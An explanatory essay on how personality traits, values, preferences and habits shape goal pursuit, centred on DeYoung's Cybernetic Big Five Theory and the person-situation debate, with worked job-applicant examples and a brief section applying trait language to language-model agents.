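# How personality traits influence the pursuit of goals and the making of decisions

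## What personality traits, goals and preferences are

Personality traits are relatively stable tendencies to act, feel and think in certain ways. Psychologists measure them mostly with questionnaires. Economists measure related characteristics, such as patience and willingness to take risks, and in the past few years researchers have tried both sets of tools on AI systems. In much of this work, researchers are trying to explain why two people, or two programs, pursue the same goal so differently.

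Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Owen, each want to finish a grant application by Friday. Ruth starts on Monday with a list of the sections and does the budget first, because that is where her applications usually go wrong. On Wednesday the finance office rejects it. She is cross for an hour, redoes it, and on Thursday evening decides the application is good enough and sends it. Owen reads around the topic until Wednesday and begins with the paragraph that interests him most. The finance office rejects his budget too, and he spends the afternoon wondering whether the project is any good. He writes through Thursday night and keeps changing sentences until the deadline on Friday.

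The two researchers share a goal, meaning a represented outcome that guides what someone does until they reach it or drop it. DeYoung (2014), in *Cybernetic Big Five Theory*, defines goals in nearly the same way, as representations of a desired future state, and adds that a person need not be conscious of them. By Friday evening neither researcher has the goal any more, but whatever made Ruth start on Monday remains and will probably influence when she starts her next tax return.

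That leftover is a trait, a relatively stable tendency to act, feel or think in a certain way when a certain kind of situation arises. DeYoung objects to psychologists who describe traits as independent of context, and cites Tellegen's older formula, in which a trait is a disposition to show reaction R under condition S. Broad traits have broad conditions (rewards, punishments, uncertainty, other people), so most situations involve at least one of these and the trait looks unconditional. DeYoung also reserves the word "trait" for reactions to kinds of situation that have existed in every human culture, so he counts being argumentative as a trait but being a trial lawyer as an adaptation to one sort of society. Other psychologists draw the line elsewhere. "Disposition" is a more general word without this restriction.

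Owen's gloom on Wednesday afternoon is a state, meaning how he feels at one moment rather than how he usually feels. The psychologist William Fleeson, on whose work DeYoung relies, had people report repeatedly on their behaviour over ordinary days. A person's behaviour showed many levels of a trait within one day, but their average level stayed much the same from week to week and matched their questionnaire scores well. So we can learn little about Owen from one bad Wednesday, but if most rejections make him gloomy for an afternoon, that tendency is a trait.

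DeYoung finds two claims in sentences like "Ruth started early *because* she is conscientious." The first is a prediction that she would probably start early this time, since she usually does. The second is that whatever makes her conscientious in general also helped to cause her early start on this particular Monday. The prediction is fairly safe, but the causal claim needs an account of the mechanism, such as the idea that traits are settings of a control system, and evidence that traits predict and cause behaviour.

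Owen also thinks an unoriginal application is hardly worth sending. Originality is one of his values. A value is a broad aim that someone treats as important across many situations and uses to judge actions. Unlike a goal, it can't be completed. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, use kindness to show how a value differs from a trait with the same name. Someone with the value is motivated to be kind, while someone with the trait tends to be kind. The two often go together, and some researchers regard values as little more than surface expressions of traits. To see whether values and traits differ in stability, Lake and colleagues measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and the traits of 2,424 of them. The more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be.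 Traits were about equally stable whether strong or weak, though slightly less so at the extremes. This is modest evidence that values and traits are separate, and it relies on self-reports.

A preference ranks one option above another. Ruth would rather send a plain application on Thursday than a slightly better one at the last minute. Economists often summarise such rankings with a preference parameter, a number for how someone trades one good against another, such as money now against money later. *Personality Traits and Career Role Enactment* (de Jong, Wisse and colleagues, 2019) places preferences between traits and behaviour. In one of its two surveys, 279 American employees filled in a trait questionnaire and three weeks later reported which roles they liked at work and which they took on. Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness predicted which roles they liked, which in turn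 predicted the roles they took on. But a preference that lasts for decades and applies to many kinds of choice, as patience might, is hard to tell from a trait except by who is measuring it.

A skill is how well someone does something, while a trait is how often or how readily they do it. Ruth may be good at budgeting but hate it. *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing* argues that standard items in trait questionnaires partly measure how competently people behave. A high score for being organised could then mean that someone organises often, or that they are good at it.

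Habits are narrower than traits. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, defines habits as heavily practised behaviours that cues set off automatically, without the person having the goal in mind. Suppose Owen opens his email every time he sits down at his desk. One way to check whether this is a habit is to remove the payoff. If the mail server is down all week and he still clicks on the inbox each morning, he is responding to the desk rather than the hope of mail. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* treats the difference between habits and goal-directed acts as one of degree, with goal-directed acts depending more on the desired outcome and habits more on the setting. Bouton's experiments also suggest that habits can lapse when the setting changes, whereas a trait should persist.

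### The Big Five, and a possible sixth

By the 1990s most personality psychologists had settled on five broad traits, the Big Five. Researchers identified them by applying factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which ratings rise and fall together, to the adjectives people use to describe themselves and others in many languages. The same five traits also appeared in questionnaires that weren't designed to find them. Everyone falls somewhere on the scale for each trait, and the examples below describe people towards the high end.

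- Conscientiousness: working hard and in an organised way. Ruth lists the sections on Monday and does the risky one first.
- Neuroticism: a readiness to feel negative emotion. After the finance office's rejection, Owen doubts the whole project.
- Openness: curiosity and a taste for the unconventional. An applicant rewrites the research question halfway through the week because a better one has come up.
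- Extraversion: being active, assertive and drawn to rewards. An applicant rings the funder to talk the idea through and comes away keener.
- Agreeableness: warmth and cooperation. An applicant puts their own draft aside to comment on a colleague's.

The Big Five traits sit in the middle of a hierarchy. In DeYoung's version, each splits into two "aspects" (agreeableness, for instance, into compassion and politeness), and the aspects sit above narrower traits called facets. The questionnaire that Lake and colleagues used divides conscientiousness into organisation, productiveness and responsibility. Psychologists have not agreed on the number of facets or what they are. DeYoung also puts two very broad traits, stability and plasticity, above the Big Five because scores on the five are correlated.

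Narrow traits within the same broad trait are only loosely correlated, so two people can have the same conscientiousness score for different reasons. One may be tidy but write slowly, while the other is disorganized but writes four pages a day, and they would handle a deadline very differently. For this reason, DeYoung objects when researchers give people a brief Big Five questionnaire and then claim to have "measured personality". There are many traits, and the Big Five are only the main ways in which they vary together.

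Some psychologists count six broad traits instead of five. The HEXACO model, which Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee developed from the same kind of adjective ratings, keeps extraversion, conscientiousness and openness much as they are in the five-trait model. It redraws agreeableness and neuroticism (which becomes emotionality), and adds honesty-humility. Ashton and Lee define honesty-humility as a tendency to be fair and genuine with others, cooperating with them even when one could exploit them without retaliation (given in *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating*). Its four facets are sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. In one questionnaire item, given in *Assessing the Power of the HEXACO to Predict Professional Burnout*, people rate whether they would refuse to use flattery to get a raise, even if they thought it would work.

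Researchers disagree about whether honesty-humility is a new trait or an old one under a new name. *Connectedness to Nature and to Humanity* describes it as having no direct counterpart in the Big Five and overlapping only slightly with agreeableness. DeYoung thinks the politeness aspect of agreeableness already covers it, and points out that studies of questionnaires, unlike studies of adjectives, do not support six factors. For goal pursuit, the number of traits probably matters less than what they describe. A general agreeableness score may well miss the difference between an applicant who would pad the budget if nobody checked and one who would not.

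### Ambition, honesty and saving

Everyday words do not follow these definitions. Researchers have measured ambition, for example, as nearly everything on the list. Hirschi and Spurk (2021), in *Striving for success*, collected the existing scales. One measured how many levels people wanted to rise from their current position, which is a goal. Others measured how important high pay or recognition was to them, which is closer to a value. Another mixed ambition with self-confidence and enjoyment of public speaking. Hirschi and Spurk suspect these differences in measurement help explain why studies have linked ambition to lower career satisfaction, to higher satisfaction, and to neither.

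Hirschi and Spurk treat ambition as a disposition, a persistent striving for success that can attach itself to work, sport, family or politics. This seems right. Someone who wants a promotion only because the rent has gone up may lose interest once the rent is covered, whereas an ambitious person who gets the promotion starts looking for the next thing to achieve. But it is hard to separate this disposition from goals and values in a questionnaire. Hirschi and Spurk selected five items from a pool of 36. One of them, "I have challenging goals", asks about goals, and another, which says that accomplishing great things is very important to the person, is worded like a value. None of the items names a particular target, and that may be as close as a short questionnaire can get to measuring the disposition alone.

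Honesty can be a trait, a value or a rule, and the three do not always coincide in practice. Suppose Owen's pilot data are weak. If he routinely reports weak results, whoever is reading, he has the trait. If he cares a great deal about honesty but still shades the numbers under pressure, he has the value but less of the trait. The funder's ban on fabricated data is a rule, and only Owen's attitude towards it is a fact about him. *The effects of personality traits and attitudes towards the rule*, a study of cheating at university, treats such attitudes and personality traits as separate influences. A simple way to distinguish the trait from mere compliance is to ask what the person does when nobody can check, a condition that Ashton and Lee included in their definition.

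Researchers disagree about whether valuing honesty is a trait. DeYoung counts it as one because honesty matters in every culture, and treats only the explicit claim that honesty is one's highest value as something more specific to the person and their culture. Lake and colleagues would call both of these values. Their definition is more useful for studying behaviour because it leaves open whether people who value honesty act honestly, whereas DeYoung's makes it easy to assume that they do.

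Patience is a preference about how much to give up now for something larger later, other things being equal. Someone on a low wage might put a little aside every month because one broken boiler would put her in debt. Her saving alone does not show that she is patient, because other things are not equal when she is guarding against an emergency that a richer person could cover with a credit card. To learn how patient she is, one would have to see what she does once she has enough savings to cover such a bill, and she might well start spending.

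Most research on poverty deals with the opposite inference, that people who take the money now must be impatient by nature. Poorer people do, on average, choose smaller and earlier rewards more often. According to *Stuck in Time*, this could be because impatience leads people into poverty or because poverty shortens the horizon over which they choose. There is some evidence that circumstances have an effect. A study of low-income households in Singapore, described in *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences*, found that relieving people's debts reduced their bias towards the present. Debt relief should not change a deep-seated trait very quickly, but it can easily change how hard it is to wait. People in the same financial position may still differ in patience, but a single decision to save or spend is poor evidence of how patient someone is.

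### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces more text. Its behaviour comes from training and is not written by hand. In the first phase, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of a vast number of internal connections until the model predicts a huge body of text well. In later phases, called post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests or solve harder problems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes more of the recent progress to post-training, and to extra computation while a model is in use, than to larger models. The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the finished model.

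An agent is a language model that acts in steps with tools, for example by running commands or searching the web. The software around the model, called the harness, controls what the model sees, which tools it may call and when it has to stop (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026). In Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model. The full record of an agent's steps on one task is a trajectory. Like Ruth and Owen, agents with similar success rates can take different sequences of actions (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, *Agent Behavior Maps*, 2026).

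Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, use "trait" for tendencies that recur across tasks and distinguish one agent from another. Applied to an AI system, the word refers only to a pattern of behaviour and does not imply that the system feels anything. DeYoung's requirement about human cultures must be dropped for AI systems.

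## How traits could work as settings of goal-directed behaviour

Saying that Ruth started early because she is conscientious explains little unless we know what goes on inside a conscientious person. DeYoung bases his description on cybernetics, the study of systems that pursue goals and correct themselves using feedback. The usual example is a thermostat, which has a target temperature, measures the room and turns the heating on when the room is too cold. Two thermostats with the same target can behave differently if one switches on after a drop of half a degree and the other after a drop of three. In Cybernetic Big Five Theory, personality traits come from differences of this sort between people.

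### The cycle of goal pursuit

DeYoung divides goal pursuit into five stages. A goal becomes strong enough to guide what the person does next (goal activation). The person chooses an action (action selection) and carries it out (action). They then work out what happened (outcome interpretation) and compare it with what they wanted (goal comparison). If the two match, the person moves on to another goal. If not, they try again, with the same action or a different one, or give the goal up.

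In practice most of these stages run at the same time. Someone writing a cover letter may also be noticing that the second paragraph sounds pompous and half planning an email to a referee. People interpret and compare almost constantly, before, during and after an action. The process is still drawn as a cycle because people can rarely act on two different goals at once, unless one of the actions is very well practised. Their actions therefore mostly come one after another, and it is convenient to arrange the other stages around them.

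Goals also nest inside each other. Getting a job requires getting an interview, which requires sending off an application form, so one action can complete a small goal while a larger one remains unfinished.

### Settings and the contents of memory

To get through this cycle, a person needs mechanisms, such as one that detects a mismatch between what they wanted and what they got, and something in memory for the mechanisms to work on. DeYoung sorts these memory contents into goals, interpretations (how the person thinks things stand, and whether that is good or bad) and strategies (plans, skills and routines). Every healthy person has the mechanisms. His central claim is that the mechanisms have fairly stable settings, which he calls parameters, and that these settings differ from person to person and produce traits. A trait is the pattern of behaviour that a parameter causes.

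"Characteristic adaptations" are memory contents that last for weeks or longer. A general readiness to guard against bad outcomes is a trait, while always checking the stove before leaving the house is a characteristic adaptation. Each can influence the other. A cautious person, for example, will probably pick up more routines like the stove check. But traits and characteristic adaptations are separate, which would explain how two people can have the same goal in memory and pursue it differently.

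The table below gives the function that DeYoung assigns to each broad trait, with the narrower traits it covers.

| Trait | Function | Narrower traits |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Exploring through action and going after particular rewards | Assertiveness (wanting a reward), enthusiasm (enjoying it) |
| Neuroticism | Defending against uncertainty, threat and punishment | Volatility (anger or flight), withdrawal (hesitating or giving up) |
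| Openness | Exploring through thought and perception | Intellect (finding logical and causal patterns), openness in a narrower sense (finding patterns in what one sees and hears) |
| Conscientiousness | Protecting distant or abstract goals from disruption | Industriousness (putting distant goals first), orderliness (following rules, including one's own) |
| Agreeableness | Cooperating, and fitting one's goals and plans to other people's | Compassion (caring about others), politeness (holding back aggression and rudeness) |
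| Stability | Protecting goals, interpretations and strategies from impulses | Conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism |
| Plasticity | Creating new goals, interpretations and strategies | Extraversion and openness |

Here, a reward is anything that indicates progress towards a goal, a punishment is anything that shows that a goal can't be reached, and a threat is anything that makes reaching it less likely. Uncertainty, or "psychological entropy", increases as the questions "What is happening?" and "What should I do?" become harder to answer. Neuroticism depends on how readily an increase in this uncertainty triggers a defensive response.

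Agreeableness differs from the other traits. Any creature with goals has to respond to rewards and threats, but in principle it could pursue some of its goals without considering anyone else. DeYoung thinks people have mechanisms for agreeableness because humans depend on each other to survive.

Someone can be high in both stability and plasticity, keeping to a plan while thinking of alternatives, because the opposite of stability is instability and the opposite of plasticity is rigidity. In one study that DeYoung cites, people reported how often they did 400 things. The behaviours linked to stability were mostly ones that people high in it did less often, such as losing their temper and going without sleep. Those linked to plasticity were ones that people high in it did more often, such as attending public lectures and telling jokes. However, Replication Index's *No Evidence for A Higher-Oder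 Plasticity Factor* (2020) disputes that extraversion and openness share the common factor called plasticity. If it is right, the theory's account of plasticity has nothing to explain, though its account of the functions of the Big Five could still be correct.

### One rejection, four applicants

Suppose Nadia and Tom apply for the same job with the same qualifications and get the same two-line rejection. They differ only in neuroticism, which is high in Nadia and low in Tom.

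Nadia and Tom have both just acted, so the next stage of the cycle is outcome interpretation. People high in neuroticism tend to favour negative information when they categorise and remember things. Nadia therefore takes the email as evidence about herself and remembers the last rejection, while Tom remembers that two hundred people applied. At goal comparison, both find a mismatch because neither has the job. The email is a punishment with respect to this job and a threat to the larger goal of having any job.

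Nadia's defences respond to this more readily than Tom's. If she is volatile, she may get angry and write something unwise to the recruiter. If she tends more towards withdrawal, she will probably hesitate. While she still thinks she could get a job, she is anxious, and she opens the next application form, looks for reasons they might turn her down, and closes it. If she decides nobody will ever hire her, she is closer to depression and stops looking for work.

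When the cycle starts again, her active goal may be to avoid another rejection. DeYoung points out that goals like this are a problem because they don't specify what to do instead. She could fully achieve this one by not applying anywhere. Tom still has his original goal, so he is choosing between vacancies.

Priya and Sam get the same email. Both are about average in neuroticism, but Priya is high in conscientiousness and Sam is low. Both are disappointed for an evening. The next morning Priya's goal of getting a job becomes active again, although there are more pleasant things to do. She asks the employer for feedback, finds that her CV left out the experience they wanted, and rewrites it without looking at her phone. On Friday she notices that she has sent only two applications and feels that something is wrong. Sam has also sent two, but comparing this with his goal does not bother him.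 He wants a job as much as she does, but on most days a friend suggests lunch and that becomes his active goal instead. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Decision-Making Competence* applies the theory similarly to a student who makes passing an exam, rather than seeing friends, the active goal and stays at home to study.

Another applicant could be as orderly as Priya but less industrious, and keep a well-organised spreadsheet of vacancies while sending few applications. Conscientious behaviour can also come with worry. DeYoung describes a study in which managers each tended to feel more neurotic when they were acting more conscientiously, even though the more conscientious managers were less neurotic in general. He tentatively suggests that working hard towards a goal makes people notice whatever might get in its way.

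These episodes illustrate the theory's predictions. How long real people persist after setbacks has to be judged from separate evidence.

### Gray, Higgins and Fleeson

Much of this account of reward and threat comes from the psychologist Jeffrey Gray, who attributed approach and avoidance to different systems in the brain. As DeYoung presents it, an approach system energises action when there are signs of reward. An inhibition system slows people down when their motives conflict, for example when they want a job but dread being turned down. A fight-flight-freeze system responds to threats when the only aim is to escape. DeYoung links the approach system to extraversion, inhibition to withdrawal, and fight-flight-freeze to volatility.

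DeYoung, however, extends inhibition from conflict between goals to uncertainty of any kind. For example, an applicant might want a job and not fear rejection, but be unable to tell from the advertisement what the job requires. This applicant has little conflict between goals but, on DeYoung's account, should still slow down, and people high in withdrawal should slow down most.

E. Tory Higgins was more interested in how people choose strategies. He proposed that people with a promotion focus concentrate on achieving good outcomes, while those with a prevention focus concentrate on avoiding bad ones. A job applicant with a promotion focus might send a bold letter to the best firm in the city, while one with a prevention focus might check the dates on her CV a third time. Some psychologists classify these focuses as characteristic adaptations, partly because a situation can put people into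 either one. DeYoung replies that experimenters can also get introverts to act extraverted, and nobody concludes from this that extraversion isn't a trait. He counts a habitual focus as a trait because every culture has good and bad outcomes.

Prevention focus resembles neuroticism, but a person could have one without the other. The woman checking her CV may be calm. Her focus should help us predict what she does before sending the application, and her neuroticism should help more in predicting what she does after a rejection. DeYoung asserts that parameters of universal mechanisms can explain regulatory focus, but he doesn't say which parameters, so it is hard to derive more exact predictions from his theory.

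In whole trait theory, Fleeson describes traits as DeYoung does, as stable averages of changing states, but the two disagree about causes. Fleeson explains people's states by their goals, beliefs and values. Priya, for example, works steadily because she wants a career and believes effort brings results. In his account, the broad traits then form by "accretion", as people learn which behaviours are alike and as narrow mechanisms affect each other. DeYoung accepts that this happens to some extent. Anxiety can ruin someone's sleep, for instance, and the tiredness can contribute to depression. But he doubts that accretion would produce the same five groupings in different cultures, and he cites research in which the genetic relationships among 30 traits had the same structure in Canada, Germany and Japan.

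The two theories seem to differ about what would happen if Priya stopped believing that effort brings results. In Fleeson's theory, she would lose part of what makes her conscientious, so she should act less conscientiously on average. In DeYoung's, she would lose only one interpretation. She might apply for fewer jobs, but she should keep paying her bills early and arriving on time, at least until her new habits changed the underlying setting.

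### Does naming a function explain anything?

If Nadia stops applying because she is high in neuroticism, and the evidence for her neuroticism is that she stops applying, the explanation is circular. Renaming neuroticism "sensitive defensive mechanisms" does not help. Hogan and Foster made a complaint of this kind in 2016, when they called trait theories "conceptually vacuous". DeYoung replies in *In defense of (some) trait theories* that the complaint applies only to theories that treat traits themselves as causes inside the person, and that a proper theory treats traits as patterns of behaviour and looks for the mechanisms behind them. *Global traits are not vacuous* concedes that narrow traits are circular but defends broad ones, because they have implications that could be false. If we know only that Nadia worries about job applications, we can predict only that she will worry about the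 next one. But if she is high in neuroticism, she should also react more strongly to her own errors in a dull laboratory task than Tom does to his.

I.e., the replies succeed only where researchers can measure the mechanism separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

DeYoung warns against treating a questionnaire score as a measure of the mechanism behind a trait. The evidence for a mechanism is strongest for extraversion. Extraverted people learn better than others in experiments that reward them, and in several studies, drugs that act on dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward, had different effects depending on how extraverted people were. The evidence is much weaker for conscientiousness. "Putting distant goals first" is close to what a conscientiousness questionnaire already asks about, and DeYoung says the trait's mechanism may be the least understood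 of the five. The theory therefore describes the difference between Priya and Sam well but does not yet explain much of it.

Another doubt is whether the indicators of a broad trait share a common cause. Asendorpf (2016), in *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion*, argues that broad traits are useful for describing people and predicting what they do, but not for explaining it. Different indicators of the same trait often predict different outcomes, which suggests that they have different causes. DeYoung's model partly allows for this, since he assumes that each trait has many causes as well as many indicators. The brain's reward system has many parts that can vary, and two extraverts may differ in which parts are unusual. But if the indicators of extraversion turned out to share almost no causes, it would make little sense to say that reward sensitivity explains the trait.

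DeYoung argues that most of the mechanisms behind the traits affect several stages of the cycle, so he rejects Van Egeren's earlier theory, which matched each of the Big Five to one stage. Extraversion, for example, should influence which goals become active, whether someone looks for work by phoning people or filling in forms, how energetically they look, and how pleased they are to get an interview. This is more realistic, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a link between extraversion and almost any stage would seem to support it. The claims about each trait's function are easier to test. If extraversion concerns reward, it should matter most when there is a reward to pursue, whatever the stage.

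Different traits can also produce the same behaviour. Andres (2021), in *Critical Analysis of The Cybernetic Big Five Theory*, a bachelor's thesis that is favourable to the theory overall, asks how the aggression of people low in politeness differs from that of volatile people. An answer is in DeYoung's paper, which traces anger at frustration to defensive mechanisms that even solitary mammals have, and politeness to social mechanisms that can hold anger back. A recruiter could get the same rude email from an applicant who is furious and from one who is calm but doesn't care how the recruiter feels, and couldn't tell which was which from the email alone.

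The brain evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence. DeYoung concedes that the studies linking extraversion to brain activity during rewards generally had small samples and are inconclusive. For conscientiousness, he cites two studies that found a link with the size of a region at the front of the brain that helps people keep abstract goals in mind. The link is suggestive, but it does not show what the region is doing. DeYoung states the theory in psychological terms and says it can do without the biology. Negative findings from brain studies would therefore not refute it, but its support then depends more on the behavioural experiments.

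### Other explanations of the same facts

Robert McCrae and Paul Costa explain the stability of traits more simply. In their Five-Factor Theory, traits are biological tendencies that experience does not alter. Experience shapes only the habits, attitudes and skills through which people express them. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* gives the main evidence for this view: traits are remarkably stable, all are substantially heritable, and growing up in the same family seems to do little to make people alike.

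DeYoung replies that traits are stable but far from fixed. Genetic differences account for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in adults' self-ratings, and 60 to 80 per cent when several people rate each person, which leaves room for environmental influences. McCrae and Costa also accept that drugs, brain damage and psychotherapy can change traits. DeYoung thinks this undermines their position, since other experiences change the brain too, and I see no obvious reason why therapy should be the only experience that can change traits.

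McCrae and Sutin (2018), in *A Five-Factor Theory Perspective on Causal Analysis*, describe Five-Factor Theory as a broad but largely blank template for research on causes. The theory does not explain how biology produces a given level of a trait, which is the gap DeYoung is trying to fill.

Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda instead describe a person by if-then patterns of response to situations. For example, if an employer rejects her, Nadia gives up, but if a friend criticises her, she argues. There is good evidence for such patterns, and they seem to matter about as much as a person's general level of a trait. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* reviews a study in which Dutch and Italian students rated their own Big Five traits in a wide range of situations. General differences between the students accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in their ratings, and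 so did differences in how particular students responded to particular situations. A second study, of Dutch students, added ratings by peers and put both figures at about 20 per cent.

DeYoung can explain this by attributing the general level to traits and the specific pattern to characteristic adaptations. Perhaps Nadia learned from one bad employer that arguing with employers is pointless. But it is a little too easy to explain every general tendency by a setting and every exception by something in memory. To support the explanation, researchers would need separate evidence of what Nadia learned. They could, for example, change her belief about employers and see whether the exception disappears.

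### What could refute the theory

Most of the theory's predictions concern the direction of an effect rather than its size. DeYoung also says he has no well-developed theory of how people choose actions or make decisions, so one can't predict from someone's traits which job they will apply for. A later chapter, *Integrating Cybernetic Big Five Theory with the free energy principle*, proposes a new way to model personalities by combining the theory with a general account of how complex systems persist.

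DeYoung predicts that, immediately after people reach a subgoal, assertiveness and enthusiasm will have opposite effects on their motivation to continue. Suppose a group of job applicants learn that they have an interview, which is a subgoal of getting the job. Enthusiastic people should enjoy the news most, and people who enjoy reaching a subgoal may ease off for a while afterwards. Assertive people are driven more by wanting the job itself. The more assertive applicants should therefore start preparing sooner than others who are equally enthusiastic, and the more enthusiastic ones should start later than others who are equally assertive. Researchers would have to analyse both traits together, because they tend to occur in the same people and their effects could otherwise cancel out.

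If assertiveness and enthusiasm both made people prepare sooner, that would be evidence against DeYoung's division of extraversion into wanting and liking. A weak result would be harder to interpret, because he accepts that enthusiasm also includes some wanting. Neither result would affect his claims about the other four traits.

It would be more damaging to the theory if extraverted people responded more strongly than others only to company and attention, and not to money or progress on a solitary task. The function of extraversion could not then be reward sensitivity in general. The theory would also suffer if the Big Five were absent in some cultures, since DeYoung thinks they come from mechanisms in every intact human brain. Andres mentions a study in the Bolivian Amazon in which the five traits did not appear robustly. This counts somewhat against the theory, although personality questionnaires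 may work poorly in a small society with a different vocabulary for describing people.

DeYoung also predicts that genes affect characteristic adaptations only through traits. A gene that influenced whether people became lawyers without affecting any of their traits would, in principle, refute this. But he admits that it may be exceedingly difficult to identify and measure all the relevant traits, so defenders of the theory could always respond to such a finding by saying that a relevant trait had been left out.

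Finally, researchers can build a system with adjustable settings and see what it does. DeYoung cites a computer model by Read and colleagues in which extraversion, neuroticism and a third trait resembling conscientiousness or stability are parameters of specific mechanisms. If changing one parameter produced the whole group of behaviours that people call extraversion, that would show the explanation could work. Researchers would still need evidence from people, including what happens when their traits change, to find out whether such settings cause human behaviour.

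## How well traits predict behaviour, and whether they cause it

Psychologists who say that traits shape behaviour may mean that people's behaviour is stable, that trait scores predict it, or that changing someone's trait would change what they do. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. If Ruth starts her tax return early every year only because her accountant rings her in April, her behaviour is stable but has little to do with conscientiousness. A score can also predict behaviour without the trait causing it. Suppose people with regular working hours tend both to pay their bills on time and to describe themselves as organised. Self-descriptions will then predict bill-paying even if being organised makes no difference to it.

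### Mischel's challenge and Epstein's reply

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists expected people to keep their rank order from one situation to another. The most honest child in the classroom should be among the most honest in the playground, even if all the children cheat more in one place than in the other. When Hartshorne and May studied the moral character of schoolchildren in the 1920s, they found much less consistency than expected. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed their work and several other studies, and reported that behaviour in one situation correlated with behaviour in another at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4. Some readers concluded that traits did not exist, but Mischel wrote decades later that researchers had been looking for the coherence of personality in the wrong places.

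Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists were relying too heavily on single acts. Whether Owen is late on one Tuesday depends on the bus, how he slept and whether anyone rang as he was leaving. Over twenty Tuesdays these accidents mostly cancel out, so his average lateness reflects how punctual he usually is. Epstein showed, for several kinds of behaviour, that averaging over more occasions increases reliability, which is how closely two measures of the same thing, taken in the same way, would correlate across a group of people. For example, the two measures could be each person's average lateness over twenty Tuesdays and their average over another twenty.

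The Spearman-Brown formula gives the effect of averaging. If single acts correlate r with each other, the mean of k acts has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.15 and k = 20, this is 3 / 3.85, or 0.78. To see why it rises so much, suppose that 15 per cent of the variation in single acts comes from lasting differences between people and 85 per cent from chance differences between occasions. When we add up 20 acts, the lasting part is the same each time, so its variance grows by a factor of 20 squared, or 400. The chance part is independent from one act to the next, so its variance grows only by a factor of 20. The lasting part is now 400 × 0.15 = 60 and the chance part is 20 × 0.85 = 17, so the lasting part makes up 60 / 77, or 0.78, of the total variance.

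The formula assumes that every pair of acts is equally correlated. If all twenty acts come from one setting, the high reliability applies only to that setting. If Owen gets to the office on time on twenty Tuesdays, that is good evidence that he will be on time there on other Tuesdays, but weaker evidence about whether he returns library books.

Averaging also does little to make the next single act predictable. On the same assumptions, people's mean lateness over twenty Tuesdays would correlate only 0.34 with their lateness on the twenty-first. Even a perfect measure of their usual punctuality would reach only 0.39, the square root of 0.15. This is close to the ceiling Mischel reported for single acts, so his figures are compatible with Epstein's, which are for averages.

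Fleeson's later studies found both patterns in the same people. Participants carried handheld computers for a few weeks and rated their current behaviour several times a day, on a scale of 1 to 7 for each of five traits. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) reports that the typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other. Their behaviour varied about as much as their emotions did. But people's average ratings for one week typically correlated about 0.9 with their averages for another week. Averaging can produce a correlation this high even when single reports are only weakly correlated. If someone makes 35 reports a week and single reports correlate only 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the weekly average a reliability of 0.9. Fleeson concludes that Mischel's side of the debate was right about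 behaviour at a given moment, and that the trait psychologists were right about trends over time.

The stability might still come from people's surroundings. Someone who spends every week in the same office, next to the same talkative colleague, will behave much the same from week to week whatever her personality. In *Trait Enactments as Density Distributions* (2015), Fleeson and Law examine this possibility. They also ask whether people's behaviour varies as much as they report, since earlier studies had relied on self-reports from everyday situations. To answer both questions, researchers have to put different people through the same situations and have observers rate their behaviour.

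Phone records measure behaviour without relying on self-report. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* analysed 28,692 days of smartphone use by 780 people, recording how often they opened each app and how long they used it. A statistical model trained on six days of each person's behaviour picked out the right person from all 780 with an accuracy of 35.8 per cent from how often they opened apps, and 38.5 per cent from how long they used them. Guessing would be right about 0.13 per cent of the time. So people's behaviour can be very stable. But that stability may come from their surroundings, as when a nurse's phone use follows her regular shifts, and a preference for one messaging app over another is closer to a habit than to a broad trait.

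### What a correlation of 0.20 means

Suppose conscientiousness scores correlate 0.20 with the hours people spend looking for work, and both are normally distributed. Of every 100 people above the median for conscientiousness, about 56 will be above the median for hours, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. (The proportion is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.) With a correlation of 0.40, the number would be about 63.

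For an employer choosing between Priya and Sam, 56 per cent would be hardly better than tossing a coin. But a company that hired 1,000 people with above-median scores would get about 64 more above-median workers than if it had ignored the scores.

In *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, David Funder argues that even Mischel's correlation of 0.40 is not small. He uses a standard conversion, the binomial effect size display, in which a correlation of 0.40 means that predictions are right 70 per cent of the time. However, this conversion applies when the predictor and the outcome each have only two values, with half the people in each. Most traits and many behaviours vary by degree. If we split two normally distributed measures at their medians, a correlation of 0.40 means that predictions are right 63 per cent of the time.

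Funder's comparison with situations is more convincing. He and Daniel Ozer calculated correlations from the results of three classic studies that psychologists often cited as proof of the power of situations. People were less likely to help someone in distress when they were in more of a hurry (−0.39) or when there were more bystanders (−0.38). In Stanley Milgram's experiments, obedience correlated 0.42 with the victim's isolation and 0.36 with the authority figure's closeness. A wider review of social psychology found that the typical effect of a situation was only 0.21. If correlations of this size show that situations matter, similar correlations for traits should show that traits matter too.

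The comparison is rough because experimenters choose how much their situations differ but take participants' personalities as they are. The effect of being in a hurry, for example, would probably have been larger if the experimenters had made people later. So asking whether traits or situations matter more makes little sense without specifying which situations and how much they vary.

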